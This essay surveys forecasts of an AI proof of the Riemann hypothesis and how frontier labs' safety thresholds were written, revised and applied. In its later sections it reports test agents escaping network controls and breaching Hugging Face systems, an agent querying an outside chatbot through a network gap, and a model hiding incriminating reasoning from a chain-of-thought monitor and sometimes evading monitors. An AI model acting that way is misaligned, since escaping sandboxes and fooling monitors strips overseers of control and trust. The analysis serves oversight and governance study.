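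The reasons people gave are easier to judge than the numbers. Pessimists pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and argued that the rest needed conceptual breakthroughs that the current kind of AI couldn't make. One expert thought that AI systems couldn't do creative mathematics. Optimists cited Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems and might do it within a year and a half. Many people dismissed this as a boast. His estimate was off by about two months, although a competitor solved one first.

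Metaculus forecasts varied a great deal with the wording of the question. The median date on *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which also requires publication in a journal, was in the second half of 2035, but fewer than 20 people had answered. In November 2025, 230 forecasters on isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) put the chance at 38 percent. The crowd's final figure on *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which didn't require AI to do it, was 58 percent. Some forecasters clearly expected a solution soon.

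Forecasts made after September are more telling, because the Navier–Stokes result had by then shown that Millennium problems were within reach. In RTVI's *Осталось пять «задач тысячелетия»*, the Moscow mathematician Andrei Sobolevsky predicted that most of the remaining five would be solved within five to ten years, but he did not expect all of them to be solved by New Year. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. In mid-October, ten days after OpenAI announced the quasi-Riemann result, the mathematician Terence Tao said the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI, "maybe 2050".

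Zvi shows that Metaculus forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July and had moved to 2035 by the week before it came. They were learning, but much too slowly over those four months, partly because, as Zvi points out, many forecasters don't go back to update their numbers. Claude did no better. When asked for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated.

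A few people got it right. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt $200 at even odds that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won. With enough forecasts, someone will also get the date right by luck. In July 2026 a blogger called Myk predicted that the hypothesis would fall on 21 November, which was one day off, but also predicted in the same post that Gödel's theorem would fall the following February.

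### Was Riemann the warning sign named in advance?

In response to the proof, Yudkowsky wrote that for three decades the Riemann hypothesis had been the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. The uranium isn't weapons-grade, but the process that made it may be able to enrich it further. In his view, methods that can prove the Riemann hypothesis should work on anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI.

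If he is right about the record, the proof is harder to dismiss than earlier milestones were. People couldn't say that AI had only solved the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, because they would have chosen this one beforehand.

The evidence is weaker than Yudkowsky suggests. To show that the Riemann hypothesis had symbolic importance, Understanding AI cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI told to prove it turns the solar system into computing machinery. That story is about how an innocent goal can lead a powerful machine to do terrible things. It doesn't suggest that a proof would be a sign of danger, and the catastrophe comes before any proof. Yudkowsky's best evidence is his own post of 22 December 2024, which asked readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the hypothesis. The bet that Schwartz won was made the day before.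 Together they show that people were treating the problem as a major test of AI and that Yudkowsky was treating it as a reason for alarm.

Showing that the Riemann hypothesis was the sign people named *most often* would require a count, and Yudkowsky offered no list. The leading researchers whose warning signs he collected in 2017 had named other things, such as their own work no longer feeling difficult. He was also relying on his memory of what everyone used to say, and Fischhoff and Beyth found that kind of memory unreliable. The safest version of his claim is that some people, including him, had named the Riemann hypothesis in writing as a milestone that should cause alarm.

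### Learning or a reset standard

Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Institute, shows the clearest change of mind, having kept the same standard but changed his opinion of AI. In June 2025 he said that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the Millennium problems. In December 2026, as Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* reports, he called mathematics the canary in the coal mine for science and society. He said that nobody should underestimate the raw intellectual ability of AI systems compared with people any more, and that he was worried about keeping them in line with human intentions.

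The most common complaint about the proof is that people have learned little from it, and this doesn't look like a new standard either. James Maynard, a Fields medalist at Oxford, was excited to see the problem solved but disappointed that, in his judgment, no human yet fully understands the solution. Conrad was angrier, and in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, he called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Mathematicians had stated this standard before the proof existed. *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026), a protest against a contest that began at Caltech on 30 October, accused AI companies of taking the prestige of new theorems without explaining methods, training students or doing the other things that keep a field healthy.

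But the complaint is about a proof's value to mathematicians, which has no bearing on how capable the AI is. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis in a way nobody understands may be more worrying than one whose proof people can understand.

Other critics may soon change their standard for AI. In March 2026, Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving one should take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The pessimists on the expert panel had said much the same. By their own standard, either the proof contains such an idea and AI has done what they thought it couldn't, or the problem didn't need one after all and could be solved by using known techniques on a huge scale. It will take months of reading to find out which. Nobody has understood the proof yet, so anyone who already says it only recombined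 old ideas is choosing the answer that leaves their view of AI intact.

Understanding AI raises a different doubt, that the intelligence behind the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and code. AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Narayanan had already argued that AI does much better where people can easily verify the answer, and Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* had made a version of the same objection. Yudkowsky partly accepts it, since he too expects the skill to spread only to things that people can test. The two sides disagree about how much of AI research is testable. If most of it is, a narrow skill would be enough to speed up the development of broader AI. If the difficult part is choosing which experiments to run, the proof is much weaker evidence that such a speedup will happen.

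In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster went back in August to ten predictions made in January. By early March, the forecast for how long a software task AI could complete had already looked too conservative. The forecaster had also decided that a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal had "clearly fallen", but later found the case more ambiguous. People can disagree about whether a milestone has fallen even when the prediction was written down and the scorer is honest.

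### Being alarmed in advance

In his December 2024 post, Yudkowsky concluded that if you would be alarmed by an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and you expect to hear of one sooner or later, you should feel alarmed now. He was applying a rule he calls conservation of expected evidence, which follows from the basic laws of probability.

Let A be a worrying hypothesis, such as that the dangerous transition will begin within ten years, and let E be some piece of news that would make A more likely. Then

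P(A) = P(E) × P(A given E) + P(not E) × P(A given not E).

Today's belief has to equal the average of the beliefs you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each. Suppose someone gives an outcome A a 20 percent chance. They also think there is a 30 percent chance that AI will prove a certain theorem in the next five years, and they would raise A to 50 percent if it did. The case with a proof accounts for 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 of the 20 percentage points, which leaves 5 for the case without one. So if five years pass without a proof, this person must lower A to about 7 percent (0.05 / 0.7). If they know they would stay at 20 percent instead, their beliefs are inconsistent, and they should be at 29 percent today (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2).

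Under this rule, people who are sure that a sign will come, and that it would frighten them, have no reason to wait for it before becoming frightened. They can avoid this conclusion only by being willing to relax if the sign doesn't appear on time, or by deciding that it wouldn't frighten them.

Zvi, replying in the same week of 2024, agreed with most of this but added that timing is also news. Someone who had been certain that AI would prove the hypothesis, but expected it in 2040, learned on 20 November 2026 that it had happened 14 years early. Zvi advised feeling the shock at once, undoing a little of it each day that the expected date slips, and keeping some back in case the date suddenly arrives. Both accept that a sensible person may feel a small lurch when expected news comes. Zvi felt only a small one in November, because earlier results had already shifted his expectations most of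 the way.

By contrast, in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, called the quasi-Riemann result a "colossal shock" and the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking". If he meant that the proof was more improbable, the quasi-Riemann result six weeks earlier should have made it less surprising. He may have meant that the proof was a much greater achievement, which can be true even if people expected it.

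After the proof, the odds on a prediction market that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent in a week, according to a post by Patrick McKenzie that Zvi quotes. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Zvi calls the rise an overreaction, but adds that 5 percent had been too low.

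Suppose that the Riemann proof was the only relevant news that week. The probability of an event can't be smaller than the probability of some news multiplied by the probability of the event given that news. A belief of 5 percent that would jump to 50 percent on the news is therefore coherent only if the news had at most a 10 percent chance of arriving. The superforecasters had given a 10 percent chance to any further Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year, so the jump is just about defensible for someone who agreed with them. Someone who had given the Riemann proof a 30 percent chance, and would have reacted as the market did, should already have given P versus NP at least 15 percent. The price after the jump may be roughly right, in which case the traders' mistake was to ignore what happened in the months before it.

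### When every revision points the same way

Forecasters who expect their next revision to be upward should make it now, so a long run of revisions in one direction is suspicious. Forecasts of AI's abilities have had such a run. Progress beat the forecasts for MATH and MMLU in 2022, the tournament's forecasts for the Olympiad and nearly everyone's forecast for the Riemann hypothesis. If upward and downward revisions were equally likely, the chance of six upward revisions in a row would be 1 in 64.

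Repeated revisions toward earlier dates don't prove bias. An unbiased forecaster can revise in one direction more often than the other, provided the less frequent revisions are bigger. Suppose a forecaster thinks that in any year there is a 10 percent chance that progress stalls, which would push their date for AGI back by nine years, and that otherwise the date moves one year earlier. The expected change is zero (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9), so the forecaster is consistent. Yet there is a 48 percent chance that the date will move earlier seven years in a row, and an observer would then think the forecaster was failing to learn from past revisions.

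The rule also describes an average over all the ways things might have gone, and people see only one of them. If AI is advancing fast, a forecaster who started out unsure has to revise mostly upward to reach the truth. A consistent forecaster who starts at 5 percent has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 50 percent, but with thousands of questions open at once, this will happen often. People are also more likely to check old forecasts after a spectacular success. For example, the 2021 forecasters overestimated how fast AI would become robust to deliberately misleading images, but hardly anyone mentions it.

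Telling bias from bad luck requires many forecasts that nobody selected for how they turned out. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examined about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased. So forecasters do not generally underestimate change, but they may do so on particular subjects.

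For AI, the evidence leans towards a real bias in forecasts about mathematics, since different groups using different methods missed in the same direction in 2022, 2025 and 2026. The misses share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Steinhardt's second round of forecasts shows that people can correct such a bias within a year if they revisit their earlier forecasts. The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent.

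## Whether warning thresholds set in advance are kept

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or government has said in advance that it will act. Its appeal is that people's sense of normal shifts without their noticing, while a threshold written in 2023 stays the same until somebody edits it. A company can decide what ought to worry it while the danger is still hypothetical, then act when a model reaches that level, whether or not anyone feels worried. Grace proposed much the same thing in 2021, but she wanted an outside authority to endorse the warning signs and the response, whereas AI companies have mostly written and endorsed their own.

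A company can break a promise about a warning threshold by crossing the threshold and carrying on, or it can rewrite the promise before reaching the threshold. For several years, almost all the evidence was about rewriting. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that a model it was developing might have reached the company's highest threshold for hacking ability.

### How the thresholds work

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

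OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI tracks only dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For each ability it defines a High level, at which an existing danger gets significantly worse, and a Critical level, at which a new kind of danger appears. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

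OpenAI classifies a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it "can devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

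Applying warning thresholds takes a lot of judgement. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets a score in advance that suggests a model may have reached a capability level. A group of senior staff then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, as long as it says so publicly, judges that the overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

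Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage in important settings, and one covers AI that automates research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks every company should do. It commits itself only to its own plans. Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection.

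METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies. Eight have conditions for halting development, and all twelve have a provision for updating the policy.

### How the wording has changed

Between October 2024 and July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks at least twelve times. The table lists the most relevant changes.

| Date | Company | Change | Direction |
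|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | An AI's ability to copy itself and survive no longer triggers stronger safeguards by itself; a new threshold covers AI research | Mixed |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion is no longer a tracked danger; AI self-improvement gets its own thresholds | Mixed |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | The security standard for riskier models no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
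| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Definitions of critical levels become more precise | Sharper |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | The implied promise to pause goes; regular risk reports come in | Weaker promise, more disclosure |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | A further set of levels to track, and a stronger security standard | Tighter |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | The AI research threshold no longer covers speed-ups that only offset a slowdown | Narrower |

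The timing of one of these changes looks worse than its wording. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025 and first put the stronger safeguards into effect the same month. It argued, reasonably, that the main danger at that level was large numbers of people getting around the model's safeguards, and that only a few employees could steal the model itself. But it could have made the same argument in October 2024, when it revised the list of attackers the standard was meant to stop, and instead made it in the month it had to comply.

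OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion was easier to justify under its own rules, since it had just limited the framework to dangers that could kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, told Fortune (2025) that the revised framework was "another example of the technology sector's hubris". OpenAI has since restored the danger in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, hacking, weapons and loss of control, the four risks named in the European Union's code of practice for AI companies.

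The threshold for automated AI research has moved the most. Anthropic added it in October 2024, split it into two levels in March 2025, merged them in February 2026, and revised the merged threshold in April and July 2026. Before the merger, the lower level was an AI that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Reaching it would have obliged Anthropic to make the case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic no longer promises to do so.

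Under the July version, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a likely cause. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the speed, one year would bring two years' gains, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

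The July revision considers a case in which AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose that AI progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI's help, and that AI brings it back up to ninefold. AI is then responsible for half the progress, because 9 is 3 × 3, but the pace is the same as before, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic chose this rule because it wants to catch the start of runaway improvement, and a steady trend may simply stay steady. That is a fair reason, but it means that AI could take over much of the work without meeting the threshold. Anthropic does compare the pace with the fastest extended progress it saw before AI contributed much, so the baseline can't rise as people get used to faster progress.

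### The O-rings

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs when no disaster follows them, by studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) retell the story and apply it to AI companies.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers found that the rings had eroded on earlier flights, and they openly recorded the damage. Because the shuttle came back safely each time, NASA gradually came to treat some erosion as acceptable. The launch schedule was also slipping. The night before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the seals might fail in the freezing weather. Engineers had once had to show that a flight was safe, but by then anyone who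 wanted to stop one had to show that it was unsafe. Managers overruled the engineers, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

Nobody had to be reckless for this to happen. The managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe, and they had followed their procedures.

NASA was too reassured by the shuttle's good record. *Challenger*'s last flight was the programme's 25th. If the true chance of disaster had been 1 in 25 per flight, the first 24 flights would all have succeeded 38 percent of the time (0.96²⁴). At 1 in 1,000, they would have done so 98 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is only about 2.6, so the successes were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. The eroded O-rings were evidence of danger, but NASA counted them as part of the good record. Years of AI releases without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence of safety,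 because each new model is more capable than the ones that built up the record.

Barkett and colleagues think that AI companies face all the conditions that led to *Challenger* and two other failures they study, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They stress that the companies define, run and enforce their own thresholds. Similarly, Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX's safety certification on behalf of the US aviation regulator.

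The paper acknowledges that its cases are famous disasters, so they can't show how often this kind of drift ends in one. It also acknowledges that the revisions to AI companies' policies are consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions.

Barkett and colleagues propose a test to tell drift from learning, but they have not run it. If a company is drifting, its wording should become more permissive over time, its clauses about competitors should become more entrenched, and the changes should follow competitive events. If it is learning, its thresholds should become sharper or stronger, and the changes should follow new information about safety.

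This test would be hard to run. Eight of the twelve revisions are Anthropic's, so the results would mostly describe one company. Competitors release something important nearly every month, so almost any revision follows a competitive event. One person would have to judge the direction of each change without knowing when it happened or who made it, and another would have to list the competitive events without seeing the revisions. An informal look gives mixed results. Google DeepMind's changes resemble learning, but Anthropic's change in February 2026 resembles drift.

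The test also leaves out companies that knowingly loosen a promise. The managers Vaughan studied thought the launch was safe, whereas Anthropic said the risks were serious when it weakened its promise, and it gave its reasons publicly.

### Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. A footnote let the company lower its requirements if a competitor was passing the same threshold without equivalent protection, but many people seem to have missed it or thought it unimportant.

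Anthropic (2026) said when it announced its new policy that the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It applied the stronger safeguards anyway as a precaution. However, it couldn't persuade other companies or governments to act, because it wasn't sure itself that its models had crossed the threshold.

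Anthropic had hoped that crossing a written threshold would create agreement about the danger, roughly as Yudkowsky's fire alarm would. The threshold led Anthropic to act, but it didn't make the danger obvious to anyone else, which is a limit of written thresholds.

Anthropic's other reasons are that governments have moved slowly and that one company can't provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if it stopped while others went on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

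Williams and Freund also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. They think honesty about what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep, and they like the new risk reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they argue that governments might take notice if a leading company stopped work because it thought its own models were too dangerous. A report admitting that the risk is unacceptable wouldn't have the same effect if the company carried on anyway.

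The argument about competitors is the weakest evidence that Anthropic learned something. The company had competitors in 2023 too, and its first policy already had a narrow exception for an emergency involving a reckless rival. It did learn that governments were slow and safeguards expensive, but neither is a reason to think the models are less dangerous than it thought in 2023.

### What OpenAI did when a model reached the line

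In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI hadn't planned to release. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot", according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

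In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had responded to the incident by stopping one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and putting its largest planned run on hold. It had also extended automated monitoring to all such training and testing of its strongest models whenever they use tools. Before the incident, it had monitored only the work it considered riskiest. It estimated that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

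Meanwhile a different model, Astra, was approaching the Critical level. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical ability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating and said the safeguards were now good enough. The company released the model two days later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* noted that until then the threshold had "remained theoretical".

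The company kept part of its promise. It tested for the ability it had named, announced the result before it was certain, and strengthened its safeguards before release. Astra refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the July incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

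It is harder to judge whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. It paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules and continued the rest. The two-week stop was a response to the July incident, so it's impossible to say how much OpenAI would have stopped because of the test results alone. The large training run restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical.

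OpenAI clearly missed one commitment. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it was still planning the update, and the September announcement judged Astra by the old definition. The safeguards that the framework required OpenAI to specify did not appear until the same weeks as the model that needed them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were theoretical. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained.

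The most worrying detail concerns one of Astra's main safeguards, a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, reports that Astra could control that reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI emphasised that Astra was better behaved overall and said it took the trend seriously, but it judged its safeguards sufficient for its most dangerous model while one of them was getting weaker.

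OpenAI's response to the next breach suggests it was not getting used to such incidents. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Although this breach was far smaller, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞. Its monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. The August rules give staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm if the monitor reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, so either the alert didn't rank that high or staff missed the limit. OpenAI has since described a system that can cut off a research model within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

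On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. Sol had never broken in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute said the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating of both models. The network was well protected, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. But it had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168.

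A network is either compromised or not, so such a result is easier to notice than a rising score. The institute's result confirmed that OpenAI had read its own threshold correctly, but it was published three months after Astra's release, too late to affect the decision to release.

### A pause that no threshold required

Anthropic's biggest slowdown came after it had dropped its promise to pause. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it has better misuse filters, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI capabilities research.

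This counts against the simplest account of drift, in which a company that weakens its promises then takes fewer precautions. Anthropic's April revision had allowed for this by saying the company might pause in cases the policy didn't cover. But a voluntary pause depends on the judgement of the people in charge at the time, and a threshold is supposed to work even if their judgement has shifted.

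The delay may also be too small to matter much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue during the delay, which presumably explains some of the difference between six weeks and three days.

The events of 2026 also count against Alexander's prediction that real incidents would never seem frightening. A news report carried by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes a "wave of concerns" after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed security incidents involving their models, and efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. But OpenAI released a Critical model about two months after the Hugging Face breach, so the alarm did not delay the technology for long.

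### Checks that don't rely on memory

METR's time horizon measures AI progress in a fixed unit. METR collects software tasks, times skilled people doing them, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system is less likely to succeed at tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this relationship. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, such as 50 or 80 percent. In 2025 METR estimated that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

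An hour of skilled work means the same in 2026 as in 2019, provided METR times people working without AI. If they could use the latest AI tools, the baseline would shift again.

A company could set a threshold as a time horizon and work out how long it has before models reach it. For example, METR's result for Anthropic's Mythos in May 2026 was 3.1 hours at 80 percent reliability. A threshold of one working month, or about 167 hours, would be 5.75 doublings away. Reaching it would take about 40 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and 23 months if it doubles every four.

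METR's time-horizon measure is least certain at the longest horizons, because few people will spend a month on a task so that METR can time them. It also covers mostly software tasks with checkable results, and a longer horizon doesn't translate directly into greater danger.

Dated predictions can be tied more closely to the danger itself, and OpenAI has made some good ones. In June 2025 it warned that its models were approaching the High level in biology, and the next month it rated one High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported a similar warning about hacking that December. The models' scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for hacking. A company that follows a trend can therefore predict a threshold a month or two ahead, which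 is enough time to finish safeguards already under way but probably not to invent new ones. A prediction also needs an agreed response. Some people had named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a reason for alarm, but nobody had agreed on what to do when it came.

Laws can make a company keep a promise after its staff have stopped feeling strongly about it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days.

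The first dispute came quickly, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken California's law by failing to follow its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The framework requires safeguards against a misbehaving model before OpenAI widely uses a model rated High for hacking ability inside the company. But it describes the risk as hacking ability "in conjunction with" an ability to work alone for long periods, so it's unclear whether the safeguards are needed when a model has only the first. This ambiguity did little harm when only OpenAI interpreted the framework, but it matters more once a regulator might have to.

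Companies still write the thresholds themselves, and holding them to their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate documents to meet their legal duties, so their more ambitious statements may not be legally binding.

Two more state laws, in New York and Illinois, take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), which is small for a company of that size. Illinois goes further on the lack of independent oversight, the problem that Barkett and colleagues consider most advanced. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar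 on Frontier AI*, 2026).
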